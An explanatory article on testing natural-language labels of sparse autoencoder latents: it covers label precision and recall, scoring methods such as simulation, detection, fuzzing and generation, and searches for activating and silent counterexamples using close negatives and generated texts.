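# Searching for counterexamples to natural-language labels of sparse autoencoder latents

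## Latents, their labels, and the two ways a label can be wrong

A sparse autoencoder is a neural network that represents a language model's internal state using a few active units from a very large set. Each unit is called a latent (or, in many papers, a feature), and researchers interpret the active latents as a record of what the model represents at that point in a text. Latents have no names after training, so researchers usually collect passages that activate a latent and have a second language model write a short label for it, such as "days of the week". A label that fits those passages can still fail on others. A search for counterexamples looks for texts that strongly activate the latent but don't fit the label, and texts that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

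### From activations to latents

A language model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, it represents each token as a vector of numbers, called the activation, which also carries information about earlier tokens. Single neurons are bad units to interpret because one neuron can respond to several unrelated kinds of text. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. A likely cause is superposition, in which a layer represents more concepts than it has neurons, each as a direction across many neurons.

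A sparse autoencoder tries to recover such directions. It approximates the activation vector $x$ of one token as a sum:

$$x \approx b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $b$ is a constant vector, $d_i$ is latent $i$'s fixed direction, and $f_i(x)$ is the value of latent $i$ on this token, which is zero for almost every latent. The dictionary Bricken and colleagues studied most closely split 512 neurons into 4,096 latents, and their largest had 131,072.

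Two halves do the work. An encoder computes the latent values from the activation, and a decoder rebuilds the activation from the latent values. Han, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *SAGE*, give the standard form:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_e(x - b_{\mathrm{pre}}) + b_e\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_d f + b_{\mathrm{dec}}$$

The function ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and the columns of $W_d$ are the directions $d_i$. For a single latent, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the coordinates of the activation and adds a constant. If the result is above zero, the latent is active and the result is its value. Otherwise the latent is silent. Training adjusts the weights to make the following loss small:

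$$\mathcal{L} = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \|f\|_1$$

The first term penalises poor reconstruction. The second penalises the total size of the latent values, which pushes most of them to zero. $\lambda$ sets the balance between the two terms.

The meaning of "active" differs slightly between autoencoder designs. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies, describes the main variants. Gated autoencoders compute whether a latent is active separately from how strongly it activates. JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold that a latent must exceed. TopK autoencoders keep a fixed number of latents per input, while BatchTopK applies the limit across a whole batch during training and then estimates a threshold for later use. Under TopK, a latent can therefore be inactive merely because enough other latents scored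 higher on the same token, so its inactivity alone may not mean much.

A latent's failure to fire is also weak evidence that the activation lacks the information its label describes, because another latent may carry it. One latent that Bricken and colleagues describe responds to Arabic script, but in their random examples it did not fire on five occurrences of the prefix "al-", the Arabic definite article. A different Arabic-script latent fired at exactly those places.

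### How a latent gets its label

The loss rewards reconstruction and sparsity but doesn't specify what any latent should mean, so somebody has to work out after training what each latent responds to, based on its behaviour. Because a single dictionary can contain tens of thousands of latents, people now use language models for most of this work.

Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2025) describe a typical labelling pipeline in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*. They first ran the model and its autoencoder over 10 million tokens of web text, in stretches of 256 tokens, and recorded where each latent was active. For each latent they then picked 40 activating passages of 32 tokens, put delimiters around the active tokens, and listed the activation strengths after each passage. They gave these to a language model (Llama 3.1 70B) and asked it to describe concisely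 what the passages had in common. For one latent, the passages included phrases such as "will return to" and "were forced to retreat", and the resulting label was prepositions and verbs of directional movement, often indicating a return or reversal. The group released its labels together with Neuronpedia, a public reference site where other researchers look up latents. They estimate that labelling a million latents costs about 200 dollars.

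A label depends heavily on which passages the labelling model is given. Many pipelines use only the passages that activate the latent most strongly. Paulo and colleagues found that labels made this way are concise and describe those passages well but miss much of what activates the latent more weakly. Drawing passages from the whole range of activation strengths made some labels too broad to mean much. Feldhus and Kopf (2025) add in their survey of such methods, *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, that a label's wording also depends on the prompt and on the model that writes it. A single label is also a poor match for a polysemantic latent, which responds to several unrelated patterns. Some methods from 2026 don't use passages at all. In *SAEVerbalizer*, for example, Meng, Guo and colleagues (2026) fine-tune a language model to write the label from the latent's decoder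 direction $d_i$.

A label is a hypothesis, however it was produced. Lamsiyah and colleagues grade the evidence for a label. Selected activating examples count as weak evidence, and a label has only this support when the pipeline produces it. Correct predictions on unseen activating and non-activating texts count as moderate evidence. Stronger evidence requires hard negatives (non-activating texts that resemble the activating ones), counterexamples, and a demonstration that the label distinguishes the latent from similar latents.

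### A label as a claim about all texts

A phrase such as "days of the week" must be turned into a claim before a test can refute it. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) treats a neuron's label as the claim that the neuron activates on all and only the texts that fit the label. This definition also applies to latents. A latent's label then means that, for every text in some test set, the latent's value is above zero if and only if the text fits the label.

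A label of the form "activates on X" describes only a latent's inputs, but some latents are easier to describe by what they make the model write next. Paulo and colleagues report one that leads the model to produce words about reputation and has no simple description in terms of the texts that activate it. An "activates on X" label may do badly on such a latent even if whoever wrote it understood what the latent does.

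Once a label is an "all and only" claim, every text falls into one of four cells:

| | Latent active | Latent silent |
|---|---|---|
| **Label fits** | Agreement | Silent counterexample |
| **Label does not fit** | Activating counterexample | Agreement |

A silent counterexample is text that fits the label but leaves the latent inactive or nearly so, which refutes the claim that the latent activates on all such text. If the latent instead activates strongly on something the label leaves out, that text is an activating counterexample, and it refutes the claim that the latent activates only on what the label describes. The same label can have both kinds. Huang and colleagues audited a neuron labeled "days of the week" that activated on a sentence mentioning Wednesday and on one about Philadelphia and the Declaration of Independence, but not on one about Thursday.

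Han and colleagues describe a label whose errors run in one direction. Neuronpedia described a latent of the model Qwen3-4B as responding to English negative contractions using "n't". (The latent comes from a transcoder, which is similar to a sparse autoencoder but learns to reproduce a component's output from its input.) When they tested "won't" and "don't", the latent did not activate. It responded to the ending of "can't" and little else. "Won't" and "don't" are therefore silent counterexamples. Top-activating passages could not have revealed them, because those passages are selected for activating the latent.

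Counting the cells gives two measures of how often a label is right. Let $F$ be the set of test texts that fit the label and $A$ the set that activate the latent. Then

$$\text{label precision} = \frac{|F \cap A|}{|F|}, \qquad \text{label recall} = \frac{|F \cap A|}{|A|}$$

Label precision is the share of fitting texts that activate the latent, and silent counterexamples lower it. Label recall is the share of activating texts that the label fits, and activating counterexamples lower it. Huang and colleagues defined both measures this way and applied them to 300 labels that GPT-4 had written for GPT-2 XL neurons, all from the small group that had scored best on GPT-4's own assessment. Average precision was 0.64, so about a third of the texts that fitted a label did not activate its neuron. Average recall was 0.50, so half of the texts that activated a neuron did not fit its label.

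This would not have shown up in plain accuracy. Paulo and colleagues estimate that activating passages make up less than 0.01% of the relevant passages for a latent, so a label that fits nothing would be right more than 99.99% of the time on ordinary text.

### Why precision and recall trade places

These two words are swapped in some papers, along with "false positive" and "false negative", because authors differ on what they treat as making the prediction. The arithmetic is the same in either case.

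In the definitions above, the label predicts and the latent's behaviour is the truth that it has to match. Many authors start from the other end. They have a concept in mind, such as reasoning or Arabic script, and ask how well a latent detects it. Now the latent predicts and the presence of the concept is the truth. Suppose that 1,000 passages include 50 that fit a label, and that the latent is active on 30 of those and silent on 20. Suppose also that it is active on 10 passages that do not fit and silent on the remaining 940. The invented counts come out as follows:

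| | Label as predictor of the latent | Latent as detector of the concept |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 30/50 = 0.60 | 30/40 = 0.75 |
| Recall | 30/40 = 0.75 | 30/50 = 0.60 |
| False positives | 20 silent counterexamples | 10 activating counterexamples |
| False negatives | 10 activating counterexamples | 20 silent counterexamples |

The F1 score, the harmonic mean of precision and recall, is 0.67 in both columns. Accuracy is also the same whether the label is used to predict the latent or the latent to predict the label, because the two agree on 970 of the 1,000 passages.

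Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, name errors as if the latent were a detector. A false positive occurs when a text without reasoning activates a supposed reasoning latent, so the text is an activating counterexample to the label "reasoning". A false negative occurs when the latent does not activate on a paraphrase of a reasoning text. Huang and colleagues use the opposite convention. Their "Type I error", the statistical term for a false positive, is a text that fits the label but does not activate the neuron.

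"Sensitivity" is more confusing, because it has at least three meanings in this literature. Bricken and colleagues call a latent sensitive if it is usually on when the concept is present, which is label precision. When Paulo and colleagues write that labels made from top passages have lower sensitivity, they mean that these labels miss more of the activating passages, so label recall is lower. In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025), sensitivity is the probability that a latent activates on new texts resembling its known activating examples, and no label is involved. It is safest to check which denominator each paper uses.

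### What has to be settled before the search

Whether a text is a counterexample depends on several decisions that the label doesn't specify. A researcher who makes these decisions after seeing the results can create or remove counterexamples at will.

Label recall and label precision both depend on the threshold above which a latent counts as active. In the training data of Bricken and colleagues, 0.13% of tokens are Arabic script. Among tokens that activate the Arabic-script latent at all, 81% are Arabic script. The figure is 25% among tokens that barely activate it and 98% among those with an activation above 5. Label recall for the same latent and label is therefore 0.81 with a threshold of zero and 0.98 with a threshold of 5. Raising the threshold can lower label precision but never raise it, because Arabic tokens that activate the latent weakly then count as silent. Ma and colleagues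 used two thresholds. They counted a text as activating if it exceeded half of the latent's maximum on the original reasoning samples, and as silent only if it stayed below a tenth of that threshold, or 5% of the maximum. Texts in between count as neither, which makes counterexamples harder to find but also harder to dismiss.

Latents take a value on every token, whereas labels usually describe something about a passage. A common solution, used by both Ma and colleagues and Huang and colleagues, is to give a passage the highest value that the latent reaches on any of its tokens. This hides some errors. For example, Arabic characters often take up two tokens, and the Arabic-script latent typically fires only on the last one. The first token is then a counterexample to the label "Arabic script", but the passage still gets a high value because the latent fires on the last token. Of the two standard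 scores for labels, detection tests them on whole passages and fuzzing tests them on marked tokens.

Text length also matters, because a latent's activation on one token can depend on much earlier tokens. Paulo and colleagues found that 15% of the latents in one large dictionary never fired on 256-token texts, but only 5% never fired on 1,024-token texts, the length used to train that dictionary. They also expected their 32-token examples to miss latents that respond to longer spans. So if a short text fits a label but doesn't activate the latent, the same text might well activate it at the end of a longer document. Ma and colleagues used 64-token texts throughout their corpora.

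A person, a program or a language model must also judge whether a text fits the label, and the judge's mistakes look like counterexamples. Huang and colleagues used GPT-3.5 to build and sort their test sentences. They checked the sentences by hand and found over 95% valid. Most of the mistakes were on labels about spelling, so they switched to a simple pattern-matching program for those. Bricken and colleagues judged DNA sequences with a formula based on runs of the letters A, T, C and G, but it missed sequences with spaces, punctuation or missing bases, on which the DNA latent correctly activated. If the formula's judgments were taken at face value, those sequences would count as activating counterexamples to a correct label.

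A vague label can be read in more than one way, so a judge's verdict can depend on its interpretation even when it makes no mistake. Huang and colleagues decided that "between 2000 and 2003" includes 2003, and they left sentences with no clear answer out of their test sets. Han and colleagues discuss a latent for code that keeps parallel processes from interfering with one another, which Neuronpedia's label described as especially concerned with "lock-related constructs". The latent ignores a sentence about a man turning the lock on a door. That sentence is a silent counterexample if the label is read broadly, but a strict reader would say the label never covered it, and the wording doesn't settle which reading is right.

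The hardest of these decisions is which texts a label should cover, and researchers often leave it unstated. When Paulo and colleagues replaced their web text with a corpus closer to the training data, keeping the stretches the same length, the share of latents that never fired in the dictionary they examined fell from 15% to 1%. A label tested on one corpus may thus describe a latent that behaves differently on another. The problem is worse with artificial texts, because a search can produce strings that no corpus contains. Bricken and colleagues wanted descriptions of latents to hold up on a diverse dataset that could include synthetic or unusual examples made to test them. That standard is demanding, and a researcher who wants labels only for ordinary prose can reasonably use a weaker one. The right texts also depend on the kind of label. Lamsiyah and colleagues point out that a latent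 for a grammatical contrast should still fire when the vocabulary changes, while a latent for a particular word need not. Replacing every word of a sentence with a synonym is therefore a fair test of the label "passive constructions" but not of "the word *terrestrial*".

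## How labels are scored, and why close non-activating texts matter

Nobody can test a label on all text, so every score depends on a sample of passages. Passages that activate the latent test the label's recall, and passages that don't activate it test the label's precision. Researchers have usually picked the non-activating passages at random. Random passages rarely fit a label about something specific, so the label can be far too broad and still score well.

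### Simulation scoring

The older of the standard scores comes from work on neurons. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 both to label the neurons of GPT-2 XL and to score the labels. Atkinson and Feucht (2024) describe the procedure in their course notes, *Automated Interpretability*. GPT-2 XL was run over 50,000 excerpts, and GPT-4 was shown the 20 that activated a neuron most strongly. GPT-4 wrote a short label from these excerpts. Then, acting as a simulator, it was given only the label and some text and had to predict the neuron's activation on every token.

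The simulation score is the correlation between the predictions and the true activations. If $s_t$ is the simulated activation on token $t$ and $a_t$ is the true one, then

$$\rho = \frac{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})(a_t - \bar{a})}{\sqrt{\sum_t (s_t - \bar{s})^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (a_t - \bar{a})^2}}$$

where the bars mark averages. A score of 1 means that the predictions rise and fall in exact proportion to the truth, and a score near 0 means that the label didn't help.

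Bills and colleagues treated this correlation as a cheap stand-in for a more demanding test called ablation scoring. In that test, they replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones inside GPT-2 XL and measured how much the model's predictions of the next token changed. For comparison, they also replaced the activations with the neuron's average value:

$$\text{ablation score} = 1 - \frac{\text{change in output with simulated activations}}{\text{change in output with the average activation}}$$

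The score is 1 if the simulated activations leave the model's output unchanged, and 0 if they do no better than a constant. Atkinson and Feucht note that ablation scoring takes a lot of compute and that the group found correlation a reasonable proxy.

Simulation scores depend on which excerpts the simulator is given. Neurons activate rarely, so a random sample may contain almost nothing to predict. The group therefore also reported "top-and-random" scores, which combine the most strongly activating excerpts with random ones. According to Paulo and colleagues, researchers adopted this mixture as the standard for latents. It introduces a bias, but it lets them use few excerpts per latent, which helps because simulation takes a lot of compute.

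Most labels still scored poorly. In its announcement of *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, OpenAI reported that just over 1,000 of the 307,200 neurons had a label that scored at least 0.8. The average top-and-random score in layer 10 was 0.147. OpenAI also warned that a high-scoring label could do very poorly on texts unlike those in the test, because the label only describes a correlation.

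High scores can also mislead because a label that is too broad can still score well. In their contributions list, Bills and colleagues credit Leo Gao with finding a "don't stop" neuron and being the first to notice that the labels were too broad. EleutherAI uses a similar case in a 2024 post on scoring. Suppose that a latent activates on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't", but its label is "the word *stop*". A simulator with this label will mark every "stop", and it can still achieve a high correlation.

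Suppose activation is either on or off, and a test text of 2,000 tokens contains 20 activating uses of "stop". A simulator that predicts activation on every "stop" has a correlation of 0.98 with the true activations if the text contains one other "stop", but only 0.44 if it contains 80 others. A top-and-random sample resembles the first case, because the top excerpts all contain activating uses of "stop" and the random excerpts rarely contain the word. This helps explain why the high-scoring labels that Huang and colleagues audited still fitted so many texts that did not activate the neuron.

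### How one corpus can mislead

Researchers distrusted top examples before anyone automated the labelling. *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (Bolukbasi et al., 2021) examined the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons of BERT, an early language model, in four corpora. The top sentences for neuron 221 suggested that it responded to song titles in one corpus, events with dates in another, and a third pattern elsewhere. On average, a neuron showed 2.5 distinct patterns.

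Someone with only the first corpus would have labelled neuron 221 "song titles", and every example to hand would have supported that label. The sentences about dated events are activating counterexamples to it, provided that they activate the neuron strongly by some fixed standard. (The top sentences in a corpus are only the strongest that it happens to contain, so they may be weak by comparison with another corpus.)

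Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's internal representations and partly to the corpora, each of which covers only a small part of the range of possible English sentences. The second cause applies to any label written from examples. They also found the illusion in linear combinations of neurons, which matters for sparse autoencoders because an encoder computes each latent from such a combination. Their combinations didn't come from training for sparsity, though, so the rate of 2.5 patterns per neuron is weak evidence of how often the illusion occurs in latents.

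Examples from a single corpus can also mislead if they come only from the top of the activation range. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent whose strongest examples led to a label about buffers, meaning things that separate or protect. Examples from the whole range led to a label that also covered "buff", "buffs" and Buffy, the television character. The first label distinguished activating from silent passages with 74% accuracy and the second with 93%. For another latent, the top examples led to the better label, which was about food and leftovers and scored 89%. Examples from the whole range led to a vague label about prepositions, articles and words for possession or quantity, which scored 54%.

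A test that uses only top examples can't distinguish an accurate label from one that is too broad. *Beyond Top Activations* (2025) points out that most evaluations check only whether a label matches the top-activating inputs, which measures recall and ignores precision. They measure recall only partly, because they leave out the weaker activations.

### Detection and fuzzing

Paulo and colleagues proposed that a label should work as a binary classifier that separates passages that activate the latent from passages that don't. They reasoned that a latent is inactive on nearly all text, so predicting its behavior is mostly a matter of predicting whether it activates at all. Two of their scores, detection and fuzzing, have become the usual alternatives to simulation, and they released code for both in a library called Delphi.

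Detection works on whole passages. For each latent, the group took 100 activating passages and 100 non-activating ones. They divided the activating passages into ten equal bands by activation strength and drew 10 from each, so that weak activations counted as much as strong ones. They gave a language model (usually Llama 3.1 70B) the label and five shuffled passages at a time. The model output 1 for each passage it classified as matching the label and 0 for each of the others. The detection score is the share of passages classified correctly.

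An earlier version from EleutherAI used 50 activating passages and 20 random silent ones, so a judge that always answered 1 (activating) would be right 71% of the time. The post therefore reports balanced accuracy, which averages accuracy on activating passages and accuracy on silent ones, and would give the same judge 50%.

The worked examples in the judge's prompt also affect how strictly it applies a label. In one example from Paulo and colleagues, the label is about American football positions, "specifically the tight end position". In the sample answer, a passage about tackles and guards is marked as a match, but one about a defensive end is not. Such an example gives the judge no clear rule for near misses, which are the texts that distinguish a precise label from a broad one.

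Fuzzing tests whether the label picks out the right tokens. The judge sees passages with some tokens between markers and decides whether every marked token fits the label. In EleutherAI's version, each latent gets 70 activating passages, seven from each band of activation strength. In five of the seven, the markers surround the tokens that activate the latent. In the other two, they surround randomly chosen tokens that don't, and the number of marked tokens matches the average for the other examples. All the passages activate the latent, so this version of fuzzing doesn't test whether the label would also fit text that doesn't activate it.

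The same label can score well on fuzzing and badly on detection. Paulo and colleagues describe a latent that activates on words such as "is needed" and "is". Its label describes verbs that link a subject to additional information, often in a formal tone. The label scored 0.90 on fuzzing because it describes the marked tokens well, but it scored 0.43 on detection, which is worse than guessing. The judge accepted sentences that did not activate the latent, including one in which a neuroscientist "calls the research a technologic tour de force", and rejected sentences that did. Another label, for web addresses with query parameters, scored 0.97 on fuzzing but only 0.19 on simulation. Recognising a marked web address was easy, but the simulator also had to predict which parts of the address would activate the latent.

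Across 800 labels, the rank correlation with simulation was 0.75 for fuzzing and 0.44 for detection. People also rated how well 81 labels described particular passages. Fuzzing agreed best with their ratings, at 0.69, compared with 0.60 for simulation and 0.59 for detection. These ratings are weak evidence about label precision, because a person rating a given passage can't see what else the label would fit.

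Most labels score better than chance, but not very high. On a dictionary of 131,000 latents for the model Gemma 2 9B, the median score was 0.74 for detection and 0.76 for fuzzing, compared with 0.51 on both for a random label. Both methods also cost less than simulation. Paulo and colleagues estimated that scoring 100,000 latents on 100 passages each, with Llama 70B as the judge, would cost $588 for detection, $676 for fuzzing and $3,600 for simulation, or $18,700 if the simulator had to predict one token at a time.

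Paulo and colleagues also tested two scores that don't use a judge's yes-or-no answers. Embedding scoring turns the label and each passage into vectors and checks whether activating passages lie closer to the label. Surprisal scoring checks whether the label makes activating passages easier for a language model to predict. Both compare activating passages with non-activating ones, so they depend on the choice of non-activating passages as much as detection does.

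### What random silent passages miss

Detection includes passages that don't activate the latent, so in principle it measures both precision and recall, as Paulo and colleagues say. But its measure of precision provides very little information if those passages are random.

In a hypothetical corpus of 1,000,000 passages, a latent activates on 1,000 passages, its label fits 5,000, and 800 passages meet both conditions. Label recall is 800 out of 1,000, or 80%. Label precision is 800 out of 5,000, or 16%, so the label is far too broad. The other 4,200 passages that fit the label are counterexamples, but they make up only about one in 238 of the 999,000 passages that don't activate the latent.

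If a judge that makes no mistakes tests the label on 100 activating passages and 100 random silent ones, about 80 of the activating passages and an expected 0.42 of the silent ones will fit the label. Measured precision is 80/80.42, or about 99.5%, and accuracy is about 90%. If the silent passages are close negatives instead, and 60 of the 100 fit the label, precision drops to 80/140, or 57%, and accuracy to 60%.

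| | Whole corpus | 100 activating, 100 random silent | 100 activating, 100 close negatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Label recall | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Label precision | 16% | 99.5% | 57% |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 90% | 60% |

A formula shows where the difference comes from. Let $\pi$ be the share of the test passages that activate the latent, $r$ the label's recall, and $q$ the share of the silent test passages that fit the label. Then

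$$\text{label precision in the test} = \frac{\pi r}{\pi r + (1-\pi)\,q}$$

In the whole corpus, $\pi$ is 0.001 and $q$ is 0.0042. The test with random silent passages keeps $q$ the same but raises $\pi$ to 0.5, which makes activating passages 500 times as common as in the corpus. The test with close negatives also raises $q$, to 0.6. The 57% is therefore not an estimate of the label's precision in the corpus either. It depends on how close the negatives are, and choosing closer negatives would lower it.

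A sample of 100 random silent passages is too small to measure $q$, so putting the true value of $\pi$ into the formula would not give a reliable precision. About two-thirds of such samples would contain no counterexample and give a corrected precision of 100%, while a sample with one counterexample would give about 7%. To have a 95% chance of finding at least one, a researcher would need about 710 random silent passages for this latent, and more for a label that fits less of the corpus.

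The effect on comparisons between labels is worse. Consider two rivals to the label above, again with invented counts:

| Label | Passages it fits | Of these, activating | Recall | Precision | Accuracy with random silent passages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 5,000 | 800 | 80% | 16% | 89.8% |
| Narrower | 900 | 800 | 80% | 89% | 90.0% |
| Broader | 50,000 | 950 | 95% | 1.9% | 95.0% |

The narrower label is much better than the original, but their test scores are nearly the same. The broader label gets the highest score even though it fits 49,050 non-activating passages, so a pipeline that picks the highest-scoring label would pick it. This happens because each extra activating passage that a label covers raises the score noticeably, while thousands of extra non-activating passages in the corpus barely lower it.

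Paulo and colleagues found that labels written from top examples scored slightly lower on detection than labels written from the whole range of activations, with a median of 0.72 against 0.74. The labels from top examples were better at rejecting non-activating texts, but this adds little to the score when those texts are chosen at random, while every weak activation the labels miss counts in full. The order could well be different if the non-activating texts were close to the activating ones.

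Testing on random non-activating passages catches labels so vague that they fit much of ordinary text. The label about linking verbs scored 0.43 partly because formal sentences with verbs are common. This testing misses labels that are specific but still too broad, such as "the word *stop*".

### Where close negatives come from

Paulo and colleagues acknowledge this weakness in an appendix. Most latents activate on less than 0.1% of their data, so the non-activating passages are extremely varied, and few of them are likely to contain any particular word. Testing on such passages can't show whether a latent responds to a word in general or only in a certain context. That requires non-activating passages that contain the word.

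Their suggestion is to use the latent's neighbours. As dictionaries grow, a general latent tends to give way to several more specific ones, a process known as feature splitting. The specific latents often have similar decoder directions, and the cosine between two directions measures the similarity:

$$\cos(d_i, d_j) = \frac{d_i \cdot d_j}{\|d_i\|\,\|d_j\|}$$

To test the label of latent $i$, a researcher would find the latents with the highest cosine similarity to it, collect passages that activate them, and keep those that don't activate latent $i$. If the label fits many of these passages, it describes the whole family of similar latents rather than latent $i$ specifically. Paulo and colleagues proposed this method without testing it in the paper, but they cite earlier work in which a significant fraction of labels couldn't distinguish between similar latents.

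In 2024, EleutherAI tried using passages that activate a latent's neighbours as negatives when scoring its label. The post puts the results in an appendix because the method didn't properly account for latents that activate together. A latent and its neighbour may both activate on the same passage, which then can't serve as a negative. The method also needs the dictionary to contain a suitable neighbour. For the "stop" latent, that would be one that activates on "stop" in other contexts. If no latent does this, the neighbours' passages may be about something unrelated.

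Another option is to make negatives by editing activating passages. EleutherAI suggests replacing the activating tokens with synonyms that don't activate the latent, to check whether a label about particular words is precise enough. It also suggests having a language model rewrite the context around the tokens, to check whether the label depends too much on context. These edits change one thing at a time, so a failure is easy to interpret, but they can produce odd sentences, and the latent may not activate on them for reasons unrelated to the label.

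Text similarity is a third source of close non-activating texts, and it requires no edits or neighbouring latents. An embedding model turns each passage into a vector, and passages with similar content get similar vectors. A researcher can then look for non-activating passages whose vectors are close to those of activating passages. EleutherAI mentions the older models BERT and RoBERTa as possible tools for this.

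Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025) argue in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* that automated labels tend to be too broad and ignore polysemanticity. They evaluate labels on close negative sentences, which they find by similarity, and report that these sentences refute labels more effectively and expose biases in existing methods. This fits the arithmetic above, in which a test on random text rewards broad labels.

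Their other proposals change how a labelling model writes the label, replacing a single free-form description with a structured format made up of components. This could help with the latent for buffers and Buffy, because a list can name both, while a single phrase has to leave one out or become vague enough to cover both.

Splitting a label into components also makes counterexamples easier to use. Suppose the invented label with 16% precision has two components that never fit the same passage. One fits 1,000 passages, 750 of which activate the latent, so its precision is 75%. The other fits 4,000, only 50 of which activate the latent, so its precision is just over 1%. Dropping the second component lowers the label's recall from 80% to 75% but raises its precision from 16% to 75%. If the label were a single phrase, the same counterexamples would show that it was too broad but not which part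 to remove.

Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi combine the format with a tree-based explainer that refines a label over several rounds. They report that both improve label quality. They also study how the complexity and polysemanticity of latents change from layer to layer, which would be hard to do with labels that give each latent a single meaning.

### What similarity search can and can't find

Close non-activating texts test only a label's precision. Finding texts that activate the latent but don't fit the label requires sampling activating texts, so it matters that detection draws on weak activations as well as strong ones.

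The measure of similarity also determines which mistakes a test can reveal. Suppose a latent responds to days of the week but is labeled "expressions of time". The non-activating passages closest to the activating ones will mostly mention weekdays or weekly schedules. Passages about centuries or milliseconds also fit the label, but they may be far from any activating passage, so a search around the activating passages could miss them. A search for passages close to the label itself would be more likely to find them. EleutherAI also suggests this possibility, using embeddings of the labels. The two searches find different non-activating counterexamples, so a thorough test would use both.

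An embedding model may also group passages by topic when the latent responds to something else. If a latent responds to "can't" but not to "won't", the passages most similar to its activating examples may share their subject matter but contain no contractions. They would then be little better than random passages for testing the label "negative contractions". Searching for words ending in "n't" would find better test passages than the embedding model, such as those containing "won't".

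Every such search can return only passages that are in the corpus. The 10 million tokens that Paulo and colleagues used come to 312,500 passages of 32 tokens. If a certain kind of silent counterexample occurs once in a million passages on average, a sample of that size has a 73% chance of containing none, in which case a better measure of similarity doesn't help. A larger corpus is more likely to include rare kinds of text, but it can't include kinds that nobody has written down, and if it comes from the same source it may have the same gaps. In a corpus where "stop" appeared only after "don't" and "won't", the label "the word *stop*" would have no silent counterexamples, so no search of that corpus could show that the label was wrong.

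## Writing texts that fit the label but leave the latent silent

A language model can write test passages that no corpus contains. Researchers give it a latent's label, ask for passages that fit, and run those passages through the target model to look for counterexamples, which are passages that fit the label but don't activate the latent.

### The generation score

EleutherAI tried a simple version in its 2024 post on scoring. A language model read a label and wrote ten passages that should activate the latent. The generation score is the share that did:

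$$\text{generation score} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\max_t f(x_j, t) > \tau\big]$$

Here $x_j$ is the $j$th passage, $f(x_j, t)$ is the latent's value on token $t$ of that passage, and $\tau$ is the activation threshold, usually zero. The bracket equals 1 if the latent exceeds the threshold anywhere in the passage and 0 otherwise. Paulo and colleagues trace the idea to papers from 2023 and 2024 that scored explanations of other model components this way. Some later work, such as *SAEExplainer* (2026), calls the score generative accuracy.

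Because every passage is supposed to fit the label, the score estimates label precision directly. For the earlier invented label with a precision of 16%, a researcher needed about 710 random silent passages for a 95% chance of finding one counterexample. If a language model wrote fitting passages in the same proportions as they occur in the corpus, two would give a 97% chance.

Language models don't write in those proportions, though. They tend to write the most typical examples, and a latent may activate on those but not on unusual ones. EleutherAI warns that generated passages can miss whole groups of contexts. Given the label "the word *stop*", a model might write "don't stop" several times and never write "won't stop". If it also never writes "bus stop", and the latent doesn't activate on that phrase, the label gets a high score even though it is too broad.

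The generation score can't reveal activating counterexamples, which don't fit the label, because the language model is asked only for texts that do. Suppose the label for the same latent is "the word *stop* after *don't*". Every passage written from it will activate the latent, so the label scores 1, even though it misses all the activations after "won't". Even a label that only quoted one activating passage could get a perfect score. The generation score therefore favours labels that are too narrow. Detection with random silent passages has the opposite bias, towards labels that are too broad.

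It is hard to get language models to write useful passages that don't fit the label. Passages unrelated to the label are easy to write but about as uninformative as random text, and EleutherAI notes that language models are not good at writing texts that almost contain a concept.

EleutherAI scored 300 labels for latents of GPT-2 by having a language model write passages to fit each label. For a significant fraction of the labels, none of the passages activated the latent. EleutherAI's post suggests that the label may have left out context that the latent needs, or that the language model may have been poor at writing the passages. The score alone isn't enough to distinguish these causes.

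### Pass marks that hide silent counterexamples

Some researchers reduce the results on generated passages to a pass or a fail, which can hide most of the failures. Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, had Gemini 1.5 Pro write five sentences that should activate a latent according to its label and five neutral ones. A label passed if the latent's highest activation in each sentence was, on average, higher for the first five. *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts* (2026) uses an even looser rule, which counts a label as accurate if at least one of ten trials produces any activation.

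These rules are lenient enough that the label with 16% precision would often pass. If the passages were a fair sample of those that fit the label, its average generation score would be 0.16. It would still pass the five-sentence test 58% of the time, assuming that the neutral sentences never activate the latent, and the ten-trial rule 83% of the time. Gur-Arieh and colleagues acknowledge that a yes-or-no threshold may oversimplify how a latent behaves.

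They also suspect that longer labels have an advantage in this test. A long, informative label gives the language model more to write about, so at least one token in a sentence is more likely to activate the latent. A label could therefore score better by listing more things, without being more precise about which of them activate the latent.

Written texts can also activate latents that no text in a corpus has activated. Gur-Arieh and colleagues sampled 1,850 latents of Gemma 2 2B that Neuronpedia listed as dead, meaning that no activating text was known. They labelled each latent by the words it promotes in the model's output. For each latent, Gemini wrote 150 sentences from the labels, and the group also made 1,450 random sequences of the promoted and suppressed tokens. These inputs activated 576 of the latents. Gemini's sentences activated only 70 of them, while a single token after the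 beginning-of-text marker activated 423. Fluent sentences are therefore a poor way to activate some latents, even when the label contains useful information.

### An audit of confident labels

The clearest early test of this kind is Huang and colleagues' audit of labels for neurons rather than latents. They sampled 300 labels from the roughly 1,700 with a simulation score of at least 0.8.

They used a different method for each kind of error. To test whether a neuron activated on everything its label described, they asked GPT-3.5 for 20 words or phrases that fitted the label and had it put each one in a sentence. To test whether the neuron activated on anything else, they searched a large corpus for tokens that activated it and asked GPT-3.5 whether those tokens fitted the label. The second test had to start from the neuron's activations because texts written to fit the label couldn't have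 supplied counterexamples that fall outside it.

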